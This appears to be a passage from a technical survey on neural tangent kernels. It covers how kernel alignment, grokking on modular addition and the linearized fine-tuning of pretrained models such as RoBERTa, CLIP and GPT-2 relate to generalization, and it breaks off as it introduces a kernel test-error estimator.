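Their explanation is that similar images tend to have the same label. Suppose two inputs are separated by a small angle $\theta$ and their labels differ by an amount of order $\theta$. The eigenvector of their kernel matrix with the smaller eigenvalue is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, so the squared component of the label vector along it is $(y_1-y_2)^2/2$, which is of order $\theta^2$. In a wide ReLU network the smaller eigenvalue is of order $\theta$, so the squared component scales as the square of the eigenvalue.

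With such labels, each term in the kernel norm is proportional to $\lambda_j^2/\lambda_j = \lambda_j$, so the small eigenvalues add very little. A target made from the 400th eigenfunction is instead concentrated at one small eigenvalue. Ordinary image labels don't seem to be concentrated this way. The two studies are not directly comparable, though, because Marreddy and Liu averaged over batches of 100 images and so never had more than 100 eigenvectors at a time.

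The eigenfunction labels are good evidence against a general rule that training improves the kernel, but weak evidence about how often ordinary training makes it worse. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues similarly suggest asking what is special about standard tasks that lets networks adapt to them so well, rather than why networks beat kernels.

### Shuffled and noisy labels

Shuffling the labels of real images tests whether a changing kernel indicates learning, because a network can't learn anything from shuffled labels that helps it classify new images. Göring and colleagues measured how much the kernel changed from the start to the end of training, using one minus a centered version of the kernel similarity. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, this distance did not distinguish true labels from shuffled ones.

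They repeated the test on staircase functions, which are sums of products of more and more inputs, such as $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$. With about 3,000 or more training examples, the kernel of a fully connected network moved farther for true labels than for shuffled ones. Multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference but, they report, left the test error largely unchanged. The experiment therefore shows that the amount of kernel movement is a poor guide to generalization. It does not show how accurate the trained kernels were, because they did not fit them.

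Alignment is more informative when measured on held-out examples with correct labels. Baratin and colleagues, whose VGG19 kernel aligned better with the clean test labels than with the noisy training labels, also found that with heavy noise the alignment of individual layers tended to peak when test accuracy did. In the formula above, measuring alignment on held-out labels tests the values of $g$ away from the training examples.

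A network can memorize random labels without losing what it has learned. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled cats and dogs plus 1,400 automobiles with random labels. In models with fixed features and in small or shallow networks, test error on cats and dogs rose late in training as the model fitted the automobiles. In larger and deeper convolutional networks, that error hardly rose, and it was lowest after the network had fitted every automobile's random label.

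Boncoraglio and Zdeborová reproduce this behaviour with a fixed kernel in a solvable model. In high dimensions, the kernel matrix behaves like a linear part, which captures a rule shared by all examples, plus a multiple of the identity matrix, which lets the model fit individual labels. The identity part adds only to each training example's similarity to itself, so it has no direct effect on predictions at new inputs. Fitting every label exactly gives the same predictions as ridge regression with the linear part alone, with the identity part setting the regularization strength. If the identity part is too small, the model overfits and early stopping helps. At the best ratio of the two parts, fitting all the labels, including the random ones, gives the lowest test error of any kernel in the family at any stopping time. They leave open how a deep network's training could produce such a favourable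 kernel.

### Real rules on which learned features do worse

The labels don't have to be random or come from the kernel for training to hurt. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, give an example with a simple linear rule. Their network is $f(x) = \sum_k (u_k^2 - v_k^2)x_k$, whose kernel is

$$K(x,x') = 4\sum_k (u_k^2 + v_k^2)\,x_k x_k'.$$

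All weights start at the same large value $\alpha$, so the initial kernel treats every input coordinate equally. With weak weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the network behaves like a maximum-margin classifier on this kernel until about time $(1/\lambda)\log\alpha$. It then switches abruptly to a solution that tends to use few coordinates.

"Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking" trains a diagonal linear network on 32 examples from two classes separated by a wide gap along a random direction, so the signal is spread over many coordinates. The network's test accuracy reaches 100% early in training and later falls to nearly 50%, which the paper calls "misgrokking". The kernel's accuracy should fall too, because the kernel loses the same coordinates as the network. By Lyu and Li's margin theorem, a network at this late solution classifies every input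 as the SVM on its own kernel does.

Ordinary image labels are a milder case. In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues, 2022), the fixed infinite-width NTK had lower test error on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 than very wide fully connected networks that learn features. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) likewise found that infinite-width kernels beat finite fully connected networks, even when the networks were trained with high learning rates and weight decay. However, finite convolutional networks with global average pooling, which averages the last feature map over all positions, beat the corresponding infinite-width kernels.

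Petrini and colleagues blame sparsity. A network that learns features ends up relying on a limited number of distinct neurons, and its output bends sharply where each ReLU neuron switches on. A kernel method spreads the same fit over a continuous range of neurons and produces a smoother function. For a very smooth target on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, they predict these data-scaling exponents for a network with one hidden layer:

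$$\beta_{\text{NTK}} = \frac{2d}{d-1}, \qquad \beta_{\text{features}} = \frac{d+2}{d-1}.$$

With $d = 10$ these are about 2.2 and 1.3. For less smooth targets the two exponents are equal.

For images, the smoothness that matters is smoothness under small deformations, which bend an image slightly without changing what it shows. On all three datasets, the feature-learning networks were more sensitive to these deformations than the kernel was, relative to their sensitivity to random changes of the same size. Convolution and pooling build in some of this smoothness from the start, but Petrini and colleagues note that the best architectures often acquire it only during training.

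These results don't necessarily conflict with Long's finding that training improved the kernel of a fully connected network on MNIST digits. Long's baseline was the initial kernel of a network only 94 units wide, which is a noisy version of the infinite-width NTK. Training could improve on that kernel and still fall short of the infinite-width one. Petrini and colleagues did not fit the trained networks' kernels, so their experiments don't show whether that happened.

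## Modular addition, where kernel and test accuracy improve late

On ordinary images, a few epochs of training greatly improve the kernel. In modular addition, the useful changes seem to come much later, after the network already classifies all its training examples correctly. The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime $p$. With $p = 97$, for example, $60 + 50$ gives 13. Researchers train a network on some of the $p^2$ possible pairs and test it on the rest. The network usually receives each number as a list of $p$ entries, one of them 1 and the rest 0, so nothing in the input indicates that 4 comes after 3.

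In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), a network learning addition modulo 97 classified all its training pairs correctly by step 1,000, but its test accuracy didn't reach 99% until step 33,000. Power and colleagues discovered this kind of delay in 2022 and called it grokking.

### Fitting first, changing the kernel later

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) attribute the delay in generalization to a late change in the kernel. Training starts out lazy, so the network first fits its data much as regression with the initial kernel would. If that kernel is poorly suited to the task, this fit generalizes badly. The kernel keeps changing slowly, and test error falls once the kernel suits the task.

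They give three conditions for test accuracy to improve late. The leading eigenvectors of the initial kernel must align poorly with the labels, and early training must be lazy. There must also be enough data for the network to generalize eventually, but not so much that training and test error fall together.

Their main example is a regression problem with $D$ random Gaussian inputs, each of variance $1/D$. The network and target are

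$$f(x) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\Big(h_i + \frac{\epsilon}{2}h_i^2\Big), \quad h_i = w_i\cdot x, \qquad y(x) = \tfrac12(\beta\cdot x)^2.$$

The initial kernel of a wide network is, up to a constant factor, $x\cdot x' + \epsilon^2(x\cdot x')^2$. Its eigenvalue is $1/D$ for linear functions and $2\epsilon^2/D^2$ for nearly all quadratic ones. With $D = 100$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the eigenvalue for linear functions is therefore 50 times larger, although the target has no linear part. Kernel regression needs on the order of $D^2$ examples to learn this target, while a network that learns features needs roughly $D$. Grokking is possible when the number of training examples is between those two amounts.

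With 50 training examples the network never generalized, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 its training and test errors fell together. In a grokking run, test error first rose as the network fitted a linear function to the data. The error fell only after the weights began to align with $\beta$, at around 1,000 to 2,000 epochs. Raising $\alpha$, which makes training lazier, lengthened this delay, and a small enough $\alpha$ removed it. Lowering $\epsilon$ also lengthened the delay but reduced the final test error, because the network could not rely on its initial features.

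Kumar and colleagues fit the initial kernel on this problem and plotted its test error as a baseline for the network. For later kernels, they tracked only their alignment with the target.

They also used labels taken from the eigenvectors of the initial kernel matrix, much as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did with images. On Gaussian inputs, the network generalized immediately on the first eigenvector, grokked on the 70th, and failed on the 100th. For a given eigenvector, adding enough data made training and test error fall together. The failures on late eigenfunctions of CIFAR-10 might therefore also depend on the amount of data, although those inputs and networks were very different.

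A two-layer network with 100 hidden units, trained on modular addition with 90% of the pairs modulo 23, reached perfect training accuracy by about 2,000 epochs, when its training loss was about 0.06. The test loss had also been falling, but it didn't drop below 0.06 until 3,000 to 4,000 epochs, when test accuracy rose. Some of the suddenness of grokking therefore comes from measuring accuracy, which stays flat until the correct output exceeds the others.

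The account fits transformers less well. Changing $\alpha$ also lengthened or removed the delay in a one-layer transformer, but that network departed from its linearization early in training. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a late move out of lazy training is sufficient but not necessary for grokking. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) adds that the effects of $\alpha$ can be confounded with those of other training settings. In *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues dispute that the early phase is lazy. On modular addition and two other algorithmic tasks, they found that the features entering the last layer improved gradually from the start, while the last layer adapted faster and mostly to the training examples.

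### Why the initial kernel fails at modular addition

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Do You Grok?* that so many architectures generalize badly at first on this task because of its symmetry. With these inputs and independent random starting weights, renaming the numbers doesn't change the initial kernel on average. A kernel with this symmetry must do equally well on the true addition table and on every scrambled version of it, and no kernel can do well on all of them from little data.

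They prove that, for some constant $C$, any such kernel method trained on fewer than $Cp^2$ pairs has an expected squared error at least half that of always predicting zero. To do better, a kernel method needs at least a fixed fraction of the addition table, however large $p$ is. A two-layer network that learns features can learn the task from about $p^{5/3}$ pairs, up to logarithmic factors, provided that it separates the training examples by nearly the largest margin possible given the size of its largest weight. Their experiments used $2p^{5/3}$ pairs, which is 44% of the table for $p = 97$ and 20% for $p = 997$, so the advantage grows slowly with $p$.

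For a version of the task where the network classifies triples $(a, b, c)$ by whether $a + b = c$, they also prove that the initial kernel of a moderately wide network can fit the training data perfectly. Perfect training accuracy therefore doesn't require the kernel to change.

The lower bound is on squared error, and a classifier can have a large squared error while still ranking the correct answer first. Mohamadi and colleagues leave a bound on accuracy as an open problem. The squared-error bound also covers only kernels chosen before seeing the training data, so it doesn't apply to checkpoint kernels.

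A short calculation suggests that the initial kernel's accuracy is very poor too. In a very wide network, the initial similarity of two pairs depends only on whether they have the same first number and whether they have the same second number. Suppose we know the answer for every pair except $(a,b)$, and use kernel regression to fit a separate score for each possible answer. The known pairs most similar to $(a,b)$ share one of its numbers, but none of them has the same answer, because changing only one number always changes the sum. If the kernel strongly favours functions of the form $g(a) + h(b)$, the predicted scores are approximately

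$$-\frac{1}{p-1}\ \text{ for the correct answer}, \qquad \frac{p}{(p-1)^2}\ \text{ for each wrong answer}.$$

With $p = 29$ these are $-0.036$ and $0.037$. The correct answer ranks last even though we know 840 of the 841 entries in the table. The exact scores depend on the kernel, but any kernel of this kind gives the same order if its similarities are positive and pairs that share a number are more similar than pairs that share none. This may be why test accuracy in some of these experiments starts at 0%, which is worse than guessing.

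Mohamadi and colleagues measured how much the kernel changed during training but did not fit a kernel regression with it at any checkpoint. In a two-layer network and a one-layer transformer, the kernel changed very little until the network had fitted its training data, then changed drastically. They measured the unnormalized difference between two kernel matrices, so some of the later change may be growth in the kernel's overall scale, which does not affect kernel regression. Starting from smaller weights, which makes training less lazy, removed the gap between training and test accuracy in the two-layer network but slowed learning.

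### Waves in the kernel's eigenvectors

In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin examined what the kernel learns. Lin trained the main network, which has 512 hidden units with a quadratic nonlinearity, on 70% of the pairs modulo 29. At the end of training, the leading eigenvectors of the kernel for a single output form two blocks of 56, and the eigenvalues drop sharply after each block.

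The first block consists of waves in one number, such as $\cos(2\pi k a/p)$ and $\cos(2\pi k b/p)$, with the matching sines. The second consists of waves in the sum and the difference, such as $\cos(2\pi k(a+b)/p)$ and $\cos(2\pi k(a-b)/p)$. Each of these four families has 28 members, and a perfect match scores 28. The first block scored 27.54 for the waves in $a$, and the second scored 26.53 for the waves in the sum. Random vectors scored about 1.8.

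Only the second block helps with the task. The label for answer $c$ can be written as

$$\mathbf{1}[a+b\equiv c] = \frac1p\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p},$$

which contains a constant and waves in the sum, but no waves in $a$ or $b$ alone. The first block is already present at initialization because it follows from the symmetry of the inputs. In the very wide network of the calculation above, the waves in the sum start among 784 eigenvectors that all have the same smaller eigenvalue. The initial kernel therefore meets Kumar and colleagues' condition of poor alignment in an extreme form, since the labels have no component at all along the waves that it favours.

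Test accuracy rose from 0% to 100% between epochs 75 and 100. The match between the second block and the waves in the sum started poor and improved smoothly until about epoch 100, with the fastest improvement around epoch 75. Lin found the same timing in a one-layer transformer that used waves of only two frequencies. In that transformer, the five leading eigenvectors of the kernel for the output weights scored 3.97 out of 4 for the waves in the sum.

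A kernel with strong waves in the sum treats pairs with the same answer as similar, so it should generalize well. However, Lin inspected only the spectrum and did not fit the kernel at any checkpoint. The eigenvectors show that the kernel acquires the right structure around the time of the jump, but they don't show when the kernel's own test accuracy rises.

### Delays caused by weight decay

Other explanations attribute grokking to weight decay. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) argues that once a network has fitted its data, weight decay moves it along the set of perfect fits in the direction that shrinks the weights fastest. The paper illustrates this with the linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$, trained on the single example $1 + 1 + 1 = 3$. Any weights that add up to 3 fit the example. Training quickly reaches such weights, and weight decay then slowly brings them close to $(1,1,1)$,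 where the model adds any three numbers correctly.

The kernel of this model is always $x\cdot x'$, so a delay doesn't require a change of kernel. Kernel regression without the offset would give $(1,1,1)$ at every stage of training. If grokking on modular addition worked this way, a checkpoint kernel would have high test accuracy long before the network did, but if grokking depends on a late change of kernel, the kernel should have low test accuracy at first. Kernel regression with the offset would not distinguish these two cases.

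For modular addition, the calculation with one missing pair suggests that the kernel changes during training. If the initial kernel stayed fixed, weight decay would move the network toward regression with that kernel, which ranks the correct answer last for the missing pair.

Weight decay strongly affects the length of the delay. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 17 with 27 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and momentum. Among the runs that reached 90% test accuracy, the time to reach it was almost exactly proportional to $(1-m)/(\eta\lambda)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ the weight decay and $m$ the momentum. Kim derived this formula for linear models, whose kernels never change.

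In one run, Kim also computed the network's gradients at step 2,000. The network had fitted its training data at about step 400 and reached 90% test accuracy at about step 10,500. If the gradients had stayed the same after step 2,000, the weight changes they linked to test predictions, but not to training predictions, should have shrunk in step with the late fall in test loss. These changes shrank several times more slowly, so Kim concludes that the gradients had changed substantially. This is direct evidence that a kernel from soon after fitting does not describe the rest of training, although Kim did not measure that kernel's accuracy.

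Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, combine the two explanations. As the ridge formula of Lauditi and colleagues implies, weight decay leaves some error on the labels even when the network classifies them all correctly. While the kernel of a two-layer network stays fixed, the fraction left unfitted along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\Lambda$ is

$$\frac{2\lambda}{\Lambda + 2\lambda},$$

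where $\lambda$ is the weight decay relative to the scale of the loss. The leftover error is largest, in relative terms, along the eigenvectors that the kernel represents most weakly. On modular addition these include the waves in the sum. Pracher and colleagues propose that this error keeps strengthening the kernel in those directions after training accuracy reaches 100%.

In a network trained on half the pairs modulo 97, they saw periodic structure in the kernel sharpen between updates 3,000 and 20,000. For much of that time, training accuracy had already levelled off. They also trained 7,560 networks on addition modulo 23, and the delay scaled with $1/(\eta\lambda)$, as their theory predicts. They acknowledge that this scaling is also consistent with an explanation in which the kernel stays fixed. They too inspected the kernel's structure without fitting it.

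Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because grokking also occurs without it. Kumar and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 23 using plain gradient descent without weight decay, and it grokked while its weights grew. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same with Adam. These results are also evidence against the idea that generalizing solutions must have smaller weights than the initial network. Large initial weights can still matter because they make training lazier.

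### The kernel just after fitting

Perfect training accuracy therefore doesn't reliably show that the kernel has finished improving. On modular addition, a network can reach perfect training accuracy while its kernel is still close to the initial one, and later reach nearly perfect test accuracy. Someone who judged the architecture by the earlier kernel would probably conclude that it couldn't learn the task.

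None of these studies fitted a checkpoint kernel on modular addition and measured its test accuracy, so the kernel might well improve before the network does, as it did in Long's experiments. The waves in the sum start with small eigenvalues, so strengthening them slightly could be enough to change the kernel's predictions. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found useful structure in the weights of networks that had fitted their training data but did not yet generalize. Idealized networks built from the phases of the waves in those weights already had substantial accuracy.

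Checking this would take little computation. Lin's network had fewer than 600 training pairs, so the kernel matrix for each output has fewer than 600 rows. Fitting the kernel without the offset at successive epochs would show whether its accuracy rises with the network's or much earlier.

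## Pretrained models, where the kernel is asked to predict fine-tuning

A pretrained model is a network already trained on a large general dataset, such as text from the web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset for one task, so the pretrained weights are a checkpoint partway through training. Researchers can compute the kernel at those weights, fit it to the new task's examples, and compare it with the fine-tuned network.

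Pretraining doesn't normally use the new task's labels, so this comparison avoids label reuse. The kernel also stays the same however many examples the task provides, so the comparison fairly tests how much a fixed kernel gains from more data. The offset matters more than usual, though, because a pretrained model may do well on the task before fine-tuning.

### Why pretraining should help

Let $r = y - f_{\theta_0}(X)$ be the pretrained model's errors on the new training examples, and let $u_j$ and $\lambda_j$ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the kernel matrix at the pretrained weights $\theta_0$. The smallest weight change with which the linearized model fits the new labels has squared length

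$$\|\Delta\theta\|^2 = r^\top K(X,X)^{-1} r = \sum_j \frac{(u_j\cdot r)^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

The linear approximation ignores terms of order $\|\Delta\theta\|^2$, so it stays accurate when this sum is small. Pretraining can reduce the sum by making the errors smaller, or by changing the kernel so the errors lie along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. By the alignment lemma, high alignment is necessary for a small sum but doesn't guarantee one.

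Suppose pretraining gives the two-input network $f(x) = a_1w_1x_1 + a_2w_2x_2$ the weights $a_1 = w_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = w_2 = 0.1$. One new task requires adding $0.2x_1$ to the output, and another requires adding $0.2x_2$. For the first task, the linearized model moves $a_1$ and $w_1$ by 0.1 each, which makes the real network's coefficient on $x_1$ 1.21 instead of the intended 1.20. For the second task, it moves $a_2$ and $w_2$ by 1 each, which makes the real network's coefficient on $x_2$ 1.21 instead of the intended 0.21. The weights move ten times as far in the second task, and the error of the linear approximation is a hundred times as large.

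### Fourteen language tasks

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested the kernel on RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-weight language model trained to fill in missing words. They were encouraged by Wei and colleagues' finding that kernel regression at pretrained weights came within 6 percentage points of fine-tuning on several image recognition tasks.

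Eight of the 14 tasks involve single sentences, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The other six involve pairs of sentences, such as deciding whether one follows from the other. The main experiments used 16 or 64 labelled examples per class, with scores averaged over five random samples. Some experiments used 512 examples per class.

Most experiments used a prompt, which turns the task into filling in a blank. For a film review, the prompt adds "It was" and a blank, and the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" in that blank are its outputs. The pretrained model can therefore attempt the task without any new weights. Each cell of the table below gives the kernel's accuracy in percent, then the accuracy of the network fine-tuned with stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

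| Task | Model before fine-tuning | 16 per class | 64 per class | 512 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 79.0 | 88.3 / 89.0 | 89.2 / 89.7 | 91.0 / 92.0 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 53.1 | 60.0 / 60.0 | 66.5 / 68.9 | 74.2 / 76.3 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 51.2 | 60.1 / 62.1 | 67.3 / 72.8 | 76.1 / 81.9 |
| MPQA (opinion phrases) | 68.2 | 76.4 / 83.3 | 81.2 / 84.8 | 84.4 / 88.5 |
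| MNLI (entailment, contradiction or neither) | 48.1 | 53.0 / 59.2 | 60.4 / 68.7 | 67.4 / 78.4 |
| SNLI (as MNLI, with other sentences) | 49.8 | 57.8 / 65.7 | 65.5 / 77.3 | 74.6 / 83.9 |
| TREC (question types) | 27.4 | 56.0 / 80.3 | 77.8 / 93.2 | 88.2 / 97.2 |

Malladi and colleagues write that the kernel consistently solves 12 of the 14 tasks, meaning that it reaches at least 90% of the fine-tuned score. But by the average SGD scores, it reaches that threshold on 11 tasks at both 16 and 64 examples per class, and falls short on MNLI, SNLI and TREC.

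The experiments add the pretrained model's output to the kernel's prediction as an offset. The relative scale of the two is tuned, and the offset can be left out. On SST-2, the offset could supply much of the accuracy. On RTE and QNLI, the pretrained model's accuracy is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so nearly all of the improvement must come from fitting the kernel.

The kernel falls further behind fine-tuning as the number of examples grows. The average gap over 13 tasks is 2.3 points with 16 examples per class, 3.2 with 64 and 4.1 with 512. This average leaves out TREC, where the gap narrows from 24 points to 9. The widening gap fits Vyas and colleagues' finding that a frozen kernel gains less from extra data than a network does, and label reuse can't be the reason here.

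### What the prompt changes

Without a prompt, fine-tuning puts a new classifier layer on top of the model. Malladi and colleagues trained that layer alone first, so that its random starting weights would not distort the comparison. The kernel still did much worse than fine-tuning, scoring 77.7% against 85.6% on SST-2 with 64 examples per class. With the prompt, the gap was only half a point.

The prompt's wording also affects the kernel's accuracy. Removing "It was" from the prompt, which left only a blank after the review, lowered the kernel's accuracy on SST-2 from 88.3% to 78.3%, while fine-tuning on 16 examples per class still reached 88.1%. The kernel does worse because it is fixed before fine-tuning starts, while the network can adapt to an awkward prompt during fine-tuning.

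Malladi and colleagues blame unsuitable prompts for the kernel's failures. The TREC prompt is just a blank and a colon in front of the question. MPQA examples are often only one or two words long, so "It was great" follows them unnaturally, and for MNLI and SNLI, "Maybe" joins the two sentences ungrammatically. On TREC, the kernel did better without the prompt at every training size, reaching 93.3% instead of 88.2% with 512 examples per class, which supports this explanation.

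They also prove that fine-tuning becomes lazy as width grows, if the pretrained model's errors on the prompted task shrink to zero in the same limit. They checked this assumption by measuring the average derivative of the loss with respect to the output in RoBERTa-base and the wider RoBERTa-large on nine tasks. The derivative was smaller in RoBERTa-large on four tasks, the same on two and larger on three. RoBERTa-large is also deeper, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width, but it gives the assumption little support.

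### A kernel for Adam

Practitioners usually fine-tune language models with Adam, and the ordinary NTK describes gradient descent. Early in training, with a small learning rate, Adam moves each weight by about the same amount and uses little more than the sign of its gradient. If the model's gradients stay fixed, a step on example $x_t$ changes the output at $x$ by approximately

$$-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\chi_t)\,\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\theta f(x_t)\big),$$

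where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\chi_t$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The inner product is a kernel of sorts, but it is asymmetric, since swapping the two inputs changes its value. Malladi and colleagues therefore also tried a symmetric version that takes the signs of both gradients.

The symmetric and asymmetric kernels performed similarly on most tasks. On TREC with 64 examples per class, however, the symmetric kernel scored 82.0% and the asymmetric one 21.0%, compared with 92.6% for fine-tuning with Adam. Because the theory favours the asymmetric kernel, the paper suggests that its low score may come from the unusual method needed to fit it. The derivation covers only early training, and the paper cites work by Littwin and Yang showing that no kernel can describe Adam in general when the batches are large.

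### Does fine-tuning follow the linear model?

A kernel can match the fine-tuned accuracy even if fine-tuning itself is far from linear. To test the second point, Malladi and colleagues took the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ and put them into the linear approximation,

$$f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot(\theta_{\text{FT}} - \theta_0).$$

This test puts the fine-tuned network's weights into the linear approximation, whereas Fort and colleagues put the linear model's weights into the full network. On SST-2, with Adam and 64 examples per class, the approximation scored 88.6% and the fine-tuned network 89.3%. On QNLI it scored 60.4% against 74.2%, recovering 40% of the improvement over the pretrained model. On MNLI with 16 examples per class it scored 43.6%, below the pretrained model's 48.1%.

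They also measured how much the kernel's entries changed during fine-tuning, and accepted an average relative change of up to 2. This limit is generous, since doubling every entry gives a relative change of only 1. On SNLI the change was 0.58 with 16 examples per class and 0.75 with 64, yet the kernel was much less accurate than the fine-tuned network. Using these hand-picked thresholds, they conclude that fine-tuning consistently behaves like a kernel method on 8 of the 14 tasks. Accuracies and kernel changes don't establish that the kernel and the fine-tuned network make the same predictions on individual examples.

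### Linearized fine-tuning of CLIP

In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) ran the same test on CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with their captions. They fine-tuned three sizes of its image network on eight tasks, including car models, traffic signs and satellite photographs, for 2,000 steps with batches of 128 images. Text descriptions of the classes supply the classifier layer, so CLIP doesn't need a new one.

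Putting the fine-tuned weights into the linear approximation greatly reduced accuracy. The single-task accuracies appear only in plots, but a table of related results implies average gaps of roughly 24 points for the smallest model, 18 for the middle one and 12 for the largest. These estimates could be off by a few points because they come from dividing one average by another. Fine-tuning CLIP is therefore not lazy, though it seems to get closer to lazy as the model grows.

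They then trained the linearized model directly so that it could find weights suited to the linear approximation, and most of the gap disappeared. By the same rough estimate, linearized fine-tuning came within about 4 points of full fine-tuning for the smallest model and about 1 point for the largest. The kernel at CLIP's pretrained weights, together with the offset, can therefore reach nearly the same accuracy, even though ordinary fine-tuning finds different weights.

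Pretraining greatly improves the linearized model. Starting from random weights, the smallest model averaged 27.8% accuracy on the eight tasks with linearized fine-tuning and 48.5% with full fine-tuning. Starting from CLIP's weights, both methods reached roughly 90% or more. The offset accounts for some of this, since CLIP scored 48.4% before fine-tuning.

A model pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs needed a new classifier layer for each task, and it had lower single-task accuracy when linearized. In this experiment and the unprompted language tasks, linearization worked less well when the new task didn't use the pretrained output layer.

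The linearized models were better than ordinary ones for task arithmetic, which means fine-tuning separately on several tasks and adding up the weight changes to get one model for all of them. With all eight tasks combined, the smallest linearized model averaged 76.5% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for the ordinary one, and the largest averaged 88.5%, compared with 85.1%. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's eigenfunctions. In CLIP, the eigenfunctions used for one task are concentrated on that task's images, so learning that task disturbs the others less. Linearized training takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

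### The last-layer kernel and GPT-2

Qadeer, Engel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient kernel surrogates for neural network-based regression*, tested whether the last-layer kernel, which takes less computation, can replace the full NTK. On small fully connected networks with a smooth nonlinearity, the two kernels had similar test errors, both much lower than the network's. With ReLU units, the kernels lost this advantage over the network, and the full kernel tended to do worst at fitting smooth functions. A ReLU's slope jumps where the unit switches on, so gradients with respect to the earlier layers' weights jump too, while the last-layer activations remain continuous.

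The next experiment used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to classify 359 tweets as positive or negative. A linear classifier on its last-layer activations reached 86.3% test accuracy, averaged over 50 random splits, while fine-tuning all the weights reached 83.7%. The same kind of classifier on a GPT-2 with random weights reached 57.8%.

Qadeer and colleagues showed that the last-layer kernel can beat full fine-tuning on a very small dataset, where full fine-tuning fitted 99.9% of the training tweets and probably overfitted. They did not compute the full NTK for GPT-2, so their result doesn't show whether gradients from the earlier layers would have improved the kernel.

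### Low-rank fine-tuning and larger models

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains fewer parameters than full fine-tuning by freezing each chosen weight matrix $W$ and learning a correction $BA$, where $B$ has few columns and $A$ has few rows. In the version that Malladi and colleagues analyse, $B$ starts random and $A$ starts at zero. If $G(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to $W$, then the gradient with respect to $A$ is $B^\top G(x)$, a random projection of the full gradient. Random projections approximately preserve inner products, so with a high enough rank and suitable scaling, LoRA starts with nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning. This helps explain why LoRA works when full fine-tuning is lazy, but not why it works in other cases.

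*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* fine-tunes RoBERTa-base with rank-8 LoRA and compares the model's predicted probabilities with those of its linearization. This is closer to testing individual predictions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two was 0.54 on SST-2. For comparison, the divergence between a 90% prediction and a 50% one is about 0.51 in one direction. A strong penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights reduced the divergence on SST-2 to 0.32 but lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 89.3%, while weak penalties slightly increased the divergence. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, a moderate penalty reduced the divergence from 0.21 to 0.14 with almost no loss of accuracy.

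The paper also proposes predicting performance from the kernel's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. It computes this ratio on 32 examples, after adding a small constant to each eigenvalue. With one choice of trainable weights, the condition number ranked four tasks in order of accuracy. It was much less useful for choosing which layers to train. On IMDb film reviews, it varied from about 10 to 5,900 depending on the layers chosen, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%. The condition number doesn't use the labels, so it can't measure whether the kernel suits them.

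These experiments use fairly small models. Malladi and colleagues compared kernel and fine-tuned accuracy with 125 million weights and up to 512 examples per class. The LoRA experiments use the same size of model but include larger datasets, such as the 67,000 sentences of SST-2. The largest CLIP image network has roughly 300 million weights. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) presents measurements on LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, as evidence of lazy fine-tuning, but laziness alone doesn't establish how accurate a fitted kernel would be at that size.

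Some methods already rely on the approximation. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) uses it to make low-rank updates imitate full fine-tuning. In *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley*, Shin, Rho and Kang (2026) use kernel regression at pretrained weights to estimate how much each training example contributes to accuracy, which would otherwise require fine-tuning the model on many subsets of the data. To save computation, they use the gradient of only one output, much like the simpler variant of the pseudo-NTK. They also prove that two kernels can make the same predictions when fitted on all the data and still assign different values to individual examples, so a kernel that matches fine-tuning on the full dataset may still be unreliable for estimating those values.

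## Estimating a kernel's test error from training data, and training the kernel to lower it

The kernel accuracies reported so far were measured on labelled test examples. For kernel ridge regression, one can also estimate the squared test error from the training examples alone. If the estimate is good, it can serve as a training objective. One then adjusts the weights to minimize the estimated test error of the network's kernel, rather than to make the network fit its labels.

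### Correcting the training error

Let $K$ be the kernel matrix on $N$ training examples with labels $y$, and let $\lambda$ be the strength of the ridge penalty. The fitted model's errors on its own training examples are $\lambda(K/N+\lambda I)^{-1}y$. They are usually too small to represent its errors on new examples, because the model has already used these labels. Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator*, correct for this with the estimator of the title, KARE for short:

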